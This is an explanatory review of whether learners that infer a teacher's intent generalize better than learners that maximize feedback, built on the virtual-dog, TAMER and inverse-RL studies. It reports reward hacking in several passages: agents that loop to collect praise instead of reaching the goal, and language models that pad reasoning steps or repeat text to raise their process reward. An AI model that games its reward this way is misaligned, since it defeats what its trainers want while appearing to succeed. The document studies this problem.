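# Whether Learners That Infer a Teacher's Intent Generalize Better Than Learners That Maximize the Teacher's Feedback

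## What each learner does with a reward, and why inference was expected to transfer

Evaluative feedback is any reward, punishment, praise or rating that a teacher gives in response to what a learner does. Examples include a parent scolding a child, an owner giving a dog a treat, and an engineer pressing a button marked "good" while a robot moves around a room. A *signal-maximizing learner* treats this feedback as a quantity to maximize. An *intent-inferring learner* treats it as evidence about what the teacher wants, and acts on what it concludes.

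The two learners may behave identically during the lessons but can behave differently afterwards, when they face an unfamiliar room, a blocked path, a different errand, or the teacher's absence. *Transfer* means how well a learner does under such conditions, measured against the teacher's *intended objective*. That objective is what the teacher wants achieved, which may differ from what the feedback rewarded.

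### One robot, two routes

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from reward, and a small house can illustrate its standard terms. A robot stands in the hall, and its teacher wants it in the kitchen. One door leads to a corridor, which opens onto the kitchen and the study. Another leads to the porch, from which the robot can cross the yard and enter the kitchen by the back door. Each place is a *state*, and each move through a door is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Under one policy, for example, the robot goes from the hall to the corridor and from the corridor to the kitchen.

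The teacher's goal can be expressed as a reward of 1 for arriving in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, stepping from the corridor into the kitchen has a value of 1. Stepping from the hall into the corridor has a value of 0.9, because the reward comes one move later, and stepping onto the porch has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These numbers are *action values*. An action value is the discounted total reward from taking an action and then following a given policy, which in this example is the best one. The *value* of a state is the discounted total a learner can expect if it follows its policy from that state on, so the hall's value under the best policy is 0.9.

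The robot sees none of these numbers. It sees only the teacher's feedback.

### The two learning rules

A signal-maximizing learner puts that feedback where the reward would go. Its estimate for an action is the feedback it gets now plus the discounted feedback it expects later:

Q(s, a) = f + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here f is the feedback for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state where the robot ends up, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the teacher gives +1 for entering the corridor and +1 for entering the kitchen, entering the corridor has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the robot enters it. The rule has no term for the teacher and treats praise like any other reward, so the robot will pace between hall and corridor if that yields more reward (a *positive reward cycle*).

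An intent-inferring learner keeps a list of candidate aims and revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(aim | history) ∝ P(aim) × ∏ P(feedback | state, action, aim)

P(aim) is how likely the learner thought an aim was before any lessons, and the product has one factor for each piece of feedback. Each of these factors comes from the *teacher model*, the learner's assumption about how a teacher with a given aim would react to a given action in a given state. The learner makes no other assumptions about teaching.

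*Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated household robot trained this way. The model teacher considers a move correct if it is the best available for the task. The teacher has a small chance of misjudging a move, set at 0.1 in the trials, and a chance of staying silent, which can differ for correct and incorrect moves but was set at 0.7 for both. A correct move then draws praise with probability 0.27 and an incorrect one with probability 0.03.

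In the house, that teacher could have one of three equally likely aims: the kitchen, the study or the porch. Praise for entering the corridor is nine times as likely if the aim is the kitchen or the study as it is if the aim is the porch. Praise for then entering the kitchen is nine times as likely if the aim is the kitchen as it is if the aim is the study. After both words of praise, the probabilities are about 89 percent for the kitchen, 10 percent for the study and 1 percent for the porch. The robot uses an ordinary planning algorithm to pursue the most likely aim, and switches if another becomes more likely. The learner that infers intent therefore also maximizes a reward, but it is the reward it attributes to the teacher's aim, while the other learner maximizes the teacher's reactions.

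How much the robot can infer from feedback depends on the teacher model. If the teacher is equally likely to stay silent after moves it judges correct and moves it judges wrong, silence is no evidence either way. But suppose the teacher praises 90 percent of the moves it judges correct, punishes only 10 percent of those it judges wrong, and otherwise stays silent. Allowing for the teacher's errors of judgment, silence then follows 18 percent of good moves and 82 percent of bad ones, so the robot should treat it as a sign that the move was wrong.

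Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose another model again. Their teacher chooses between praise and punishment by comparing what the robot did with what the teacher expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(β·r(actual)) / [exp(β·r(actual)) + exp(β·r(expected))]

The function r gives the reward of a whole path under the candidate aim, and β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. Under this model, praise for the porch route means it was better than the teacher feared, though the corridor may be better still. Under the 2014 model, the same praise suggests that the porch was the right route. A learner with the wrong model will draw wrong conclusions from honest feedback, a problem known as *misspecification*.

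### Actions, advantages and goals

A learner can treat feedback as evidence and still infer little from it. The narrowest inference is about which action is correct in a given state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called Advise that works this way. It subtracts the number of "wrong" labels for an action from the number of "right" ones and turns the difference, Δ, into a probability that the action is good, C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where C is the chance that the teacher labels correctly. If the teacher is right four times in five, two net approvals make an action about 94 percent likely to be good. The robot learns which door to use but not why.

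Feedback may also carry information about an action's relative worth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the idea that a teacher reports the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of the state under the learner's current policy: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, if a robot never leaves the hall but would find the kitchen from anywhere else, the hall is worth 0 to it and a step onto the porch has an advantage of 0.81. Once the robot has learned to use the corridor, the hall is worth 0.9 and the same step has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. The teacher would now mildly criticize a step they once praised, even though they want the same thing as before. People do seem to teach this way. Online participants rated the same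 first step of a virtual dog's detour on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, they gave it +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest permitted path. COACH uses the feedback directly to adjust the policy, and converges to a local optimum if teachers do report advantages. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, agrees that such feedback is mathematically distinct from a reward and is better represented as an advantage.

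The broadest reading of a reward concerns the *goal* behind the actions. Suppose someone locks the door between the corridor and the kitchen. A robot that stored correct actions walks into the corridor and stops at the locked door. A robot that stored advantages still rates the porch slightly worse than the corridor, which was true until the door was locked. Both need more lessons. A robot that inferred that the goal was to reach the kitchen plans a new route through the yard, even though it has never been there or received feedback on what to do there.

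A learner that has inferred a goal needs a map of its environment to work out how to reach it, so any advantage it has comes partly from planning. The distinction between values and goals is also not absolute. A learner with a map and exact action values for every state could recover the reward for each step by subtracting γ · max Q(s′, a′) from Q(s, a). But this would require feedback on every action in every state, which few teachers have the patience to give.

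### Why feedback read as communication should go further

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) makes the fullest argument for inference. Psychologists had tried to explain how children are socialized using the principles by which rats learn to press levers, biologists had looked for animals that reward and punish one another into cooperating, and computer scientists had let people train reward-maximizing programs. The paper argues that these efforts all went less well than expected because people use praise and blame to comment on the value of an action, while the theories treat praise and blame as rewards.

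The distinction matters because values, unlike rewards, constrain one another. A lactose-intolerant person can love mint chip ice cream and feel sick afterwards without contradiction. But someone who places a high value on opening a jar of honey and a low value on reaching into it has made a mistake, since the honey was the only reason to open the jar. If a teacher's praise expresses a value, it also carries information about whatever that value depends on. Ho and colleagues call such feedback "inferentially rich".

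A learner that infers the teacher's intent should also keep what it learned after the feedback stops. In one example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for hoarding them. If she shares only to get praise, sharing brings no reward once he leaves, and the habit should fade, which psychologists call extinction. If she took his praise as evidence that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to change her mind. She may later discover what sharing brings, such as friends, or come to like it for its own sake.

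This argument is persuasive about maximizers that keep learning after the teacher has gone and count silence as zero reward. But an engineer can turn off the learning and keep the policy. The argument also assumes that silence is uninformative, which is true of only some teachers. If a father had always praised his daughter for sharing and then stopped, she might reasonably wonder why.

A single piece of feedback can also teach a learner about a whole plan. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair from which he could reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter. His mother, who knows the object is a butcher's knife, scolds him for climbing the chair. If he learns only to avoid scoldings, he will avoid the chair but could still use a stool. If he considers why she scolded him, he may notice that the chair, counter and shiny object form one plausible plan, and conclude that the later steps are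 bad too, though he has tried neither. Ho and colleagues argue that simple association would not teach him the same thing, because refrigerators are also found alongside chairs and counters in kitchens, yet the child does not become afraid of the refrigerator.

The child cannot tell from one scolding whether his mother is worried about the knife, a fall, or the chair's upholstery. These aims predict the scolding about equally well, so he has to use his prior beliefs to choose among them. The knife would not have hurt him if he had climbed up and straight back down. If she is worried about the knife, she is scolding him for what she expects him to do next, and he has to infer that expectation along with her aim.

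Finally, a learner can use feedback on one action to judge the alternatives. If a teacher rewards the best action and punishes all the others, a learner who hears praise for action A knows that B to Z are no better. A signal-maximizing learner can't conclude this, because the reward for A implies nothing about the reward for B. Ho and colleagues say the inference works only if the teacher chooses feedback with the alternatives in view, as in the children's game of "warmer, cooler". It can fail in cases like the dog experiment, where participants praised a detour because it improved on what the dog had done before. A dog that concluded from their praise that no better route existed would have settled for the detour.

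Ho and colleagues describe their evidence about people as circumstantial. Infants and young children clearly infer goals from behavior. In one experiment they cite, 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something went on to imitate the action the adult had intended. But this work concerns imitation and observation, and researchers had rarely tested the same abilities with praise and blame. The evidence on persistence is more direct. In a 2011 trial by Cooke and colleagues, children rewarded for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended than children who had only tasted it or had no exposure to it. Yet stickers, a simple material reward, produced this result as well as praise did. The trial therefore shows that taught behavior can outlast its rewards, but gives little reason to think that inferring the teacher's intent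 was the cause.

*Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of how people interpret reinforcement learners from their behavior, notes that human teachers seem to treat such agents as responding to communicative intent. If so, a maximizer treats feedback that the teacher meant as comments on its behavior as reward to accumulate. This is a reason to expect trouble from maximizing, but it doesn't show that any particular inference will succeed.

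### A reward function as the definition of a task

Computer scientists had reached a similar expectation through different work. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem of inferring the reward function that an expert's behavior serves. They wanted the reward function because they considered it, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In the house example, a policy needs an entry for every room and fails when someone locks a door, while the reward function "one point for the kitchen" is a single line that remains correct however the doors are arranged.

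The claim is about the *true* reward function, though, and a learner has only its estimate. Many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell themselves called degeneracy. A robot that watches an expert walk from hall to corridor to kitchen, and stop there, cannot be sure whether the expert only wants to reach the kitchen or also hates going outdoors. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every policy optimal. Once the doors change, these reward functions can make different behavior optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how behavior relates to reward, it is impossible to guarantee that a reward learned under one set of environment dynamics will yield the right policies under another, even if the two are nearly alike. The same is true when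 the discount factor changes.

More variety in the lessons can remove the ambiguity. If the corridor's kitchen door is locked and the expert sets out from the hall again, an expert who only wants the kitchen will go round by the porch and the yard, while one who hates the outdoors more than they want the kitchen will stay inside. Theorists have shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit of this variety in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each learner on 100 expert demonstrations from ten environments, tested it in 1,000 unseen ones, and recorded its worst shortfall from the best achievable result. The reward learners could compute a new policy for every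 test environment, while the copying methods had to use the policy they had already learned.

| What the learner did | Shortfall ×100, evenly varied training set | Shortfall ×100, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied experts across several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
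| Inferred a reward across several, in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred a reward across several, choosing the most informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred in a single environment did slightly worse than plain copying, even though the learner planned afresh. With an evenly varied training set, inferring a reward across several environments cut the shortfall to about a fifth of that from copying in one environment. Copying across several environments achieved most of that reduction too, so much of the gain came from varied lessons and a smaller part from inference. The benefit of inference is clearest in the last row of the uneven set, where the learner could choose which environment to see next. These experiments used demonstrations. A learner that hears only "good" or "bad" from a teacher has to resolve the same ambiguity with less information.

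### Four kinds of transfer

"Generalization" can mean several things here, and the case for inference is stronger for some than for others.

The learner may face *unvisited states*, as when the robot starts in the yard but the house and goal are unchanged. Both learners then have to extrapolate. A maximizer can expect about the same reward in the yard as in similar places. An inferrer with a map can compute the way to the kitchen. Which learner does better depends on whether places that look alike require similar actions.

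The *environment may also change while the goal stays the same*, as when someone locks a door. Ng and Russell's claim fits this case best, but degeneracy also threatens it most directly, because a wrong reward that was harmless in the old layout can produce wrong behavior in the new one.

When the teacher sets a *new task*, such as going to the study, an inferred aim of "the kitchen" is as out of date as remembered praise. It can even slow learning. The Bayesian rule above assumes that the aim stays fixed, so evidence accumulates, and a robot that has heard twenty approvals pointing to the kitchen may need about twenty equally informative disapprovals before it abandons that aim. Other knowledge can carry over, such as the map, the teacher's habits, or the meaning of the teacher's words. The household robot of 2014 used feedback on finished errands to learn what words like "red" and "chair"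 referred to, so when it received a new command, it already favored the right task before any praise arrived. That was a preliminary trial with a single trainer, who was one of the researchers.

The last kind is the *absent teacher*, where the house and goal stay the same and only the feedback stops. This can happen even with the teacher in the room, since trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves. A maximizer will then unlearn correct behavior unless its designer has frozen its policy. An inferrer keeps its conclusion as long as its model of the teacher treats missing feedback as neutral.

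## Training a virtual dog to follow a path

In 2017, Ho and colleagues reasoned that people use praise and blame to comment on behavior. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people teach this way and, if so, which learners can learn from them. About 740 online participants trained virtual dogs and, in one study, a virtual child.

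The dog moves on a three-by-three grid. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The participant tries to teach the dog to move up twice and then right twice. After each move, the participant can respond with a mild shock, a scolding, nothing, praise or a few treats, which Ho and colleagues scored as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

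### A loop that pays

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. The dog can then make this round trip:

| Move | Where the dog ends up | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Middle left, on the path | +1 | 1 |
| Up | Top left, on the path | +1 | 2 |
| Right | Top center, beside the house | +1 | 3 |
| Down | Center, in the garden | −1 | 2 |
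| Down | Bottom center, in the garden | −1 | 1 |
| Left | Back at the start | +1 | 2 |

The dog is back where it began with a net gain of two points, and it can repeat the loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the house from the tile beside it earns 1 and ends the episode. Turning back into the garden brings two punishments and then four rewards, and repeating this loop forever is worth about 1.89, so a maximizer stays out. A shorter loop (down, left, up, right) also nets +2 but takes only four moves, and repeating it is worth about 4.2. A time limit doesn't remove the problem, because a dog with ten moves can walk the long loop once and still get home, earning 6 points instead of the direct route's 4.

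The teacher can fix this by halving the reward for walking along the path and leaving the garden. They can't raise the reward for reaching the house, because a treat is already the top of the scale. With the smaller rewards, the long loop nets zero. The short loop still nets half a point, but repeating it forever has a value of only 0.64, so the dog goes into the house.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that don't derive from a *potential*, a score attached to each state. Wiewiora (2003) gives the safe form as F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, and notes that no cycle of states can then yield a net gain. Ignoring discounting, suppose the four path tiles have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the way to the house. A dog that earns 3 points walking to the house must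 lose 3 walking back to the start. The teacher in the table takes back only 1 point, because the dog's last move on the way back leaves the garden and so earns praise.

A learner that treats feedback as a judgment of whether each move is correct has no reason to repeat the loop. Once it has concluded that "up" is correct on the first tile, it gains nothing from getting the same feedback again.

### How people rewarded the dog

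In Experiment 1a, 39 participants judged 24 separate moves, one for every possible step on the grid, each made by a different dog. Their feedback made the six-move loop worth +1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also checked five possible loops against each participant's own opinion of what feedback a dog would tolerate. By this measure, 36 of the 39 knowingly created at least one positive reward cycle. For example, 35 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. If they also gave that sequence around a loop, they had created a loop that, by their own account, a dog would choose to follow.

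The loops came from where participants put their praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) notes that trainers often lean toward praise and that this bias can itself create loops, but these participants rewarded and punished about equally, with an average response of −0.03. Ho, Littman and colleagues reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same data, that only one participant's feedback looked like a set of incentives for a maximizer.

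Experiment 1b tested whether it matters if responses are physical or verbal, since shocks and treats might seem like incentives, and scolding and praise like comments. One group of 40 people could use only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another group of 40 only verbal ones. The type of response made almost no difference, as 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created cycles.

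A sensible trainer might also praise each step at first and stop once the dog knows the way, in which case a loop seen early in training would be weak evidence. Experiment 2 used a dog programmed to improve regardless of what the trainer did, and then to walk the six-move loop. After two perfect days, the loop still earned +0.67 on average. After seven perfect days with a different group, it earned +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. So people wean a learner off rewards, but slowly. Even in the longer version, they still gave about 0.43 for a correct step along the path, nearly the value of ordinary praise.

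### Six learners and their trainers

In Experiment 3, the dog learned from its trainer. The experiment had three studies with 180 people each, divided among six learning algorithms. Training lasted ten game days, and each day ended when the dog reached the house or had made ten moves.

Four of the algorithms were designed to maximize reward. Two were *model-free*, meaning they had no map and learned the value of each move by trial and error. The other two were *model-based*, meaning they had a correct map and recomputed the most rewarding plan after every piece of feedback. Each type had a neutral version, which gave untried moves a value of zero, and an optimistic version, which gave them a high value, which led it to try them.

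The remaining two algorithms inferred which policy the trainer had in mind. Ho and colleagues call them *action-signaling* learners because they take feedback as a signal that an action is right or wrong. In their model of the teacher, feedback f has probability 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) after a correct move and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) after a wrong one. The ratio of the two is e^(2f), so treats are about 7.4 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, praise is about 2.7 times as likely, and silence is equally likely after either.

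The two action-signaling learners started training with different assumptions. One had a *uniform prior*, which gave equal weight to all 2,592 ways of assigning one move to each tile outside the house. The other had a *structured prior*, which assumed that the trainer saw each tile as good, bad or neutral and included only the 398 policies that would be best under at least one such assignment of values.

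All six kinds of learner came to stay on the path, but they differed in how often they reached home. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the dog got home in fewer than seven moves. Trainers of action-signaling learners succeeded more often than trainers of maximizers, and the gap grew as training went on. This held whether the dog moved at random 20 percent of the time or never. It also held when the learner was a four-year-old boy whom participants had to guide to the bathroom without letting him track mud over a white carpet. The maximizers typically walked most of the way, received praise and turned back.

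Ho, in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a thesis that reports earlier runs of the experiment, shows what happened on the tile beside the house. By the end of training, action-signaling dogs went in about 80 percent of the time, the most they could manage given their random moves. Model-free maximizers went in about half the time. In another run, without random moves, Ho counted the trainers who got at least one perfect four-move day out of their dog:

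| Learner | Trainers with a perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signaling, uniform prior | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signaling, structured prior | 26 of 28 |
| Maximizer, model-free, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Maximizer, model-based, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Maximizer, model-based, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Maximizer, model-free, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

One perfect day is an easy standard, and the simplest maximizer met it almost as often as the structured action-signaling learner, but only because it was poor at maximizing reward. A neutral dog without a map settles for the first praise it finds and may never discover the loop. A dog with a map can compute the loop from the feedback it has already had, and an optimistic dog explores until it finds one. In the 2019 studies too, people tended to have less success training algorithms that were better at maximizing reward. However, a map helped the optimistic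 dogs in the table, and in the study with the virtual child the model-based learners started further behind but improved faster.

A similar problem affects language models trained with a reward for each step of their reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that broke simple operations into needless sub-steps when part of their reward depended on the share of steps judged correct. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), models trained with two step-by-step reward methods produced repetitive text, and their reward rose as their accuracy fell. A third method, which tied each step's reward to the final outcome, avoided this. These failures are examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without serving the intended objective.

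On average, trainers lowered the rewards for walking along the path only a little over the ten days, and no faster for maximizers than for action-signaling learners. Larger cuts could have corrected the maximizers' behavior. In the first of the three studies, people gave slightly larger path rewards to the model-based dogs, which were best able to exploit them.

In the run without random moves, some trainers did adjust. Ho found that those who got a perfect day out of a maximizer had first lowered their rewards along the path, and several wrote afterwards that they had realized the dog was trying to get more rewards. This analysis includes only trainers who succeeded, so most people may never have adjusted. But it does show that the failure isn't inevitable when a learner's behavior is easy to read.

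Part of the difficulty may be that people watching a maximizer don't recognize that it is one. In the interviews for *Can you see how I learn?*, people watched a simple reinforcement learner cross a frozen lake. One participant thought it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. A trainer who sees a dog dithering outside its house may likewise conclude that it needs more encouragement.

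### The teacher's half of the result

The maximizers could learn this task. Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues tested each algorithm with 1,000 simulated teachers for each of two fixed feedback styles. An *incentive-giving* teacher moderately punished stepping into the garden or walking backward along the path, and gave a large reward for entering the house from the path. A *signal-giving* teacher moderately rewarded every step along the path or out of the garden, gave a large reward for the house, and punished everything else. The incentive-giving teacher trained all six learners. The signal-giving teacher was effective mainly with the action-signaling learners, although the neutral model-free maximizer did noticeably better than the other three maximizers.

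The action-signaling learner could learn from incentives here because the teacher punished every wrong move from a path tile, which left only one candidate action on each tile. If the teacher had punished only the garden and rewarded only the house, "up" and "down" would have been equally plausible halfway up the path. Ho and colleagues use this sparser scheme to show that the maximizer can also do better than the action-signaling learner, because it can work out the route from the reward at the end while the action-signaling learner has too little information. Experiment 3 therefore measured how well each learner suited its human teachers, and people teach in a way that suits action-signaling learners.

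But not all of them gave the signals those learners were designed for. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants of Experiment 1a by their feedback, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded permissible places, praising the dog for stepping onto a path tile even if it was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into smaller groups. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when asked what they were teaching, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of these cases. They may have meant to first teach the dog to stay on the path, or assumed that it could tell path from garden and would generalize.

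Feedback about places is even worse for a maximizer, which can collect praise by pacing up and down the path. But it also misleads an action-signaling learner, which treats praise for walking up and praise for walking back down as evidence for two different policies. People gave these responses to isolated moves by unfamiliar dogs. In live training, a learner that has already settled on "up" may rarely walk back down, so this contradiction may seldom arise.

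### What the most successful learner had inferred

In Experiment 3a, people had more success training the action-signaling learner with a uniform prior than the one with a structured prior. The structured prior adds the assumption that trainers care about tiles, so the learner treated praise for walking along the path as evidence that path tiles were good in themselves. It then needed more feedback to learn that only the house mattered. This is a small case of misspecification, and the learner recovered from it during training.

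The uniform prior avoided that mistake because it allows every combination of moves, so feedback on one tile doesn't change the learner's beliefs about any other tile. The learner keeps a separate tally for each tile, much as the Advise algorithm does, and infers nothing about a goal.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a learner differs little from a maximizer. Each piece of feedback adds an amount proportional to f to the logarithm of the learner's belief in that move. A learner that picks the most probable move therefore picks the one with the largest total of past feedback, which makes it a maximizer that ignores everything later in the day. A version that averages the feedback instead of adding it up is exactly a Q-learner (the standard model-free maximizer) with a discount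 factor of 0. Such a learner can't get caught in the garden loop, because it never accepts a scolding now for praise later. Much of the gap in Experiment 3 could come from ignoring future feedback, which a learner can do without inferring what its teacher wants.

Chuang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learner directly. Their 749 participants each trained three dogs in a corridor of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The aim was to teach the dog to head for the door from every tile. Since it started right beside the door, the trainer first had to lure it away and then reverse the lesson, all within 40 moves. A teacher who knew the algorithm could train any of the dogs in about 11 moves on average. People did much worse, and their success depended on the learner:

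| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Maximizer, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Maximizer, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Maximizer, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Maximizer, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signaling, total of feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signaling, average of feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display, one of which let trainers preview the effect of their feedback. The short-sighted maximizer clearly beat both action-signaling learners, even though all three ignore the future. The likely reason is that the maximizers gave 90 percent of the weight to the latest feedback on a move, while the action-signaling learners weighed all of it equally. A trainer who had praised an action-signaling dog for walking away from the door then had to give enough feedback to outweigh that praise. The task put learners that treat every reward as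 lasting evidence about the target at a disadvantage, because the trainer had to reward moves that would be wrong under the finished policy.

Neither experiment tested transfer. In the path-following studies, the house never moved, nobody blocked the path, and the dog started every day in the same corner. Participants were told that their bonus depended on how the dog would do alone afterwards, but the published results cover only the ten days of training. A learner has to succeed at the taught task before it can transfer what it learned, and the maximizers often did not succeed.

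The algorithms allow a prediction about unfamiliar tiles. Suppose someone puts a trained dog in the bottom right corner, two steps below the house, where it has never received feedback. The learner with the uniform prior would have no preference between its two available moves. The learner with the structured prior would go up if it had worked out that the house is good and the garden bad. It could apply what it learned to a new tile because it assumed that the trainer's feedback reflects something more general than a list of moves, the same assumption that had slowed it down on the path.

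## Predicting the trainer's reward and planning on the prediction

The model-based dogs in the 2019 study had a map and planned for the most feedback, but their trainers had trouble getting them home. Yet a very similar learner provides the best evidence that a feedback maximizer can transfer what it has learned. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people recruited online to teach a simulated frog called Kermitbot to find water in a walled grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The frog moved about every 0.8 seconds while the trainer pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it, tapping faster for emphasis.

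### Turning key presses into predictions

The frog learned through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER first works out which move each key press was about. People react late, so the version used in the grid divides the credit for each press among the moves the frog was making between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. If a trainer presses the reward key a quarter of a second into a move, 60 percent of the credit goes to the previous move and 40 percent to the current one.

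TAMER then fits a reward model, R̂(s, a), which predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. Any standard regression method can be used. In the grid, the model had roughly one prediction for each action in each cell, though feedback in one cell also slightly changed the predictions for neighboring cells. Every prediction started at zero. New feedback partly overwrote old feedback, and this kind of overwriting also helped the short-sighted maximizers in Chuang and colleagues' corridor.

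The original version of TAMER takes whichever action has the highest predicted reward. It does not model what the trainer is trying to achieve, and its only built-in assumption about the trainer is that they take time to react. Bahrpeyma therefore classes TAMER, and a later version that learns from screen images, as methods that replace the task's own reward with predicted human reward.

### What the discount factor changes

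A planner with a map can do more with the same predictions. It can put them where the signal-maximizing learner's rule had the teacher's feedback:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

With a discount factor of 0, the second term vanishes and Q(s, a) equals R̂(s, a). The agent then judges each action only by its predicted reward. These predictions can specify a policy but not a goal, because a goal affects the choice of an early move only through what the move leads to later. Knox and Stone point out that the trainer has to micromanage the agent in this case.

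With a discount factor close to 1, the same kind of model can represent a goal. If every move earns −1 except the one that reaches the water, the shortest route is best from any cell, even if someone moves a wall. But a trainer can still communicate only a route to a far-sighted learner, by giving +1 for every move along that route and −1 for every other move. Several participants described teaching in much this way, so it was an open question whether ordinary feedback contains anything more.

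To answer it, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which runs TAMER's reward model alongside *value iteration*, a standard planning method. Value iteration goes through the states, resetting each one's value to that of the best action available there. One sweep carries the value of a reward back by at least one move, and repeated sweeps carry it across the whole map. VI-TAMER made about 40 sweeps between moves, so its plan lagged behind changes in the reward model by no more than a few moves. Any bad behavior therefore came from the objective, not from poor planning. Knox and Stone supplied the map, so the frog didn't have to learn it.

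Earlier projects had mostly avoided such far-sighted learners without remarking on it. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set the discount factor below 0.9, but researchers who used human feedback had chosen values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 percent of its value.

### Sending the frog back to the start

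Knox and Stone first tried the usual setup, in which an episode ends when the learner reaches the goal. They randomly assigned trainers to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and success fell as the discount factor rose. After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one positive reward cycle, so a planner with a discount factor of 1 would never have reached the goal. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half created such a cycle.

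At a discount factor of 0, all of these trainers gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. These trainers seem to have adapted more than the dog trainers Ho and colleagues studied, although a frog that avoids the water also gives its trainer more to punish.

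An analysis of older data kept the feedback fixed and changed only the discount factor. It used 19 reward models learned from the feedback of people who had taught TAMER to drive a simulated car out of a valley. All 19 produced the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. As the discount factor rose, the car generally collected more predicted reward but performed worse. The trainers had been teaching a learner that ignored the future, so their feedback may have suited such a learner especially well.

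The only change in the second version of the task was that the frog reappeared at the start when it reached the water. Its planning continued past that reset, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise it could expect.

Suppose a generous trainer's habits add 0.5 to every reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that bonus adds up to 50 for any policy that goes on forever. If the episode ends at the water, a frog that takes the shortest route collects only about 8.7 of the bonus and misses the other 41. If reaching the water sends the frog back to the start instead, every policy gets the full 50, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best.

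The same change would have led the virtual dog to walk home. With +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, walking home earns one point per move, and a dog that restarts can repeat the walk indefinitely. The garden loops earn a third or a half of a point per move. The change doesn't make every reward scheme safe, because the dog could still choose a loop if a trainer gave more praise per move for the loop than for the route to the goal.

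With the frog, success rates were high and roughly equal at all discount factors below 1. At 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the frog to the water five times within 300 moves. Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted learner with live human reward.

### An unfamiliar cell and a blocked path

Training success gave no reason to prefer any one discount factor, so Knox and Stone tested what the frogs had learned besides the route. They took the frogs that had reached the water five times within 300 moves, placed them in new situations without a trainer, and gave them fewer than 100 moves to find the water.

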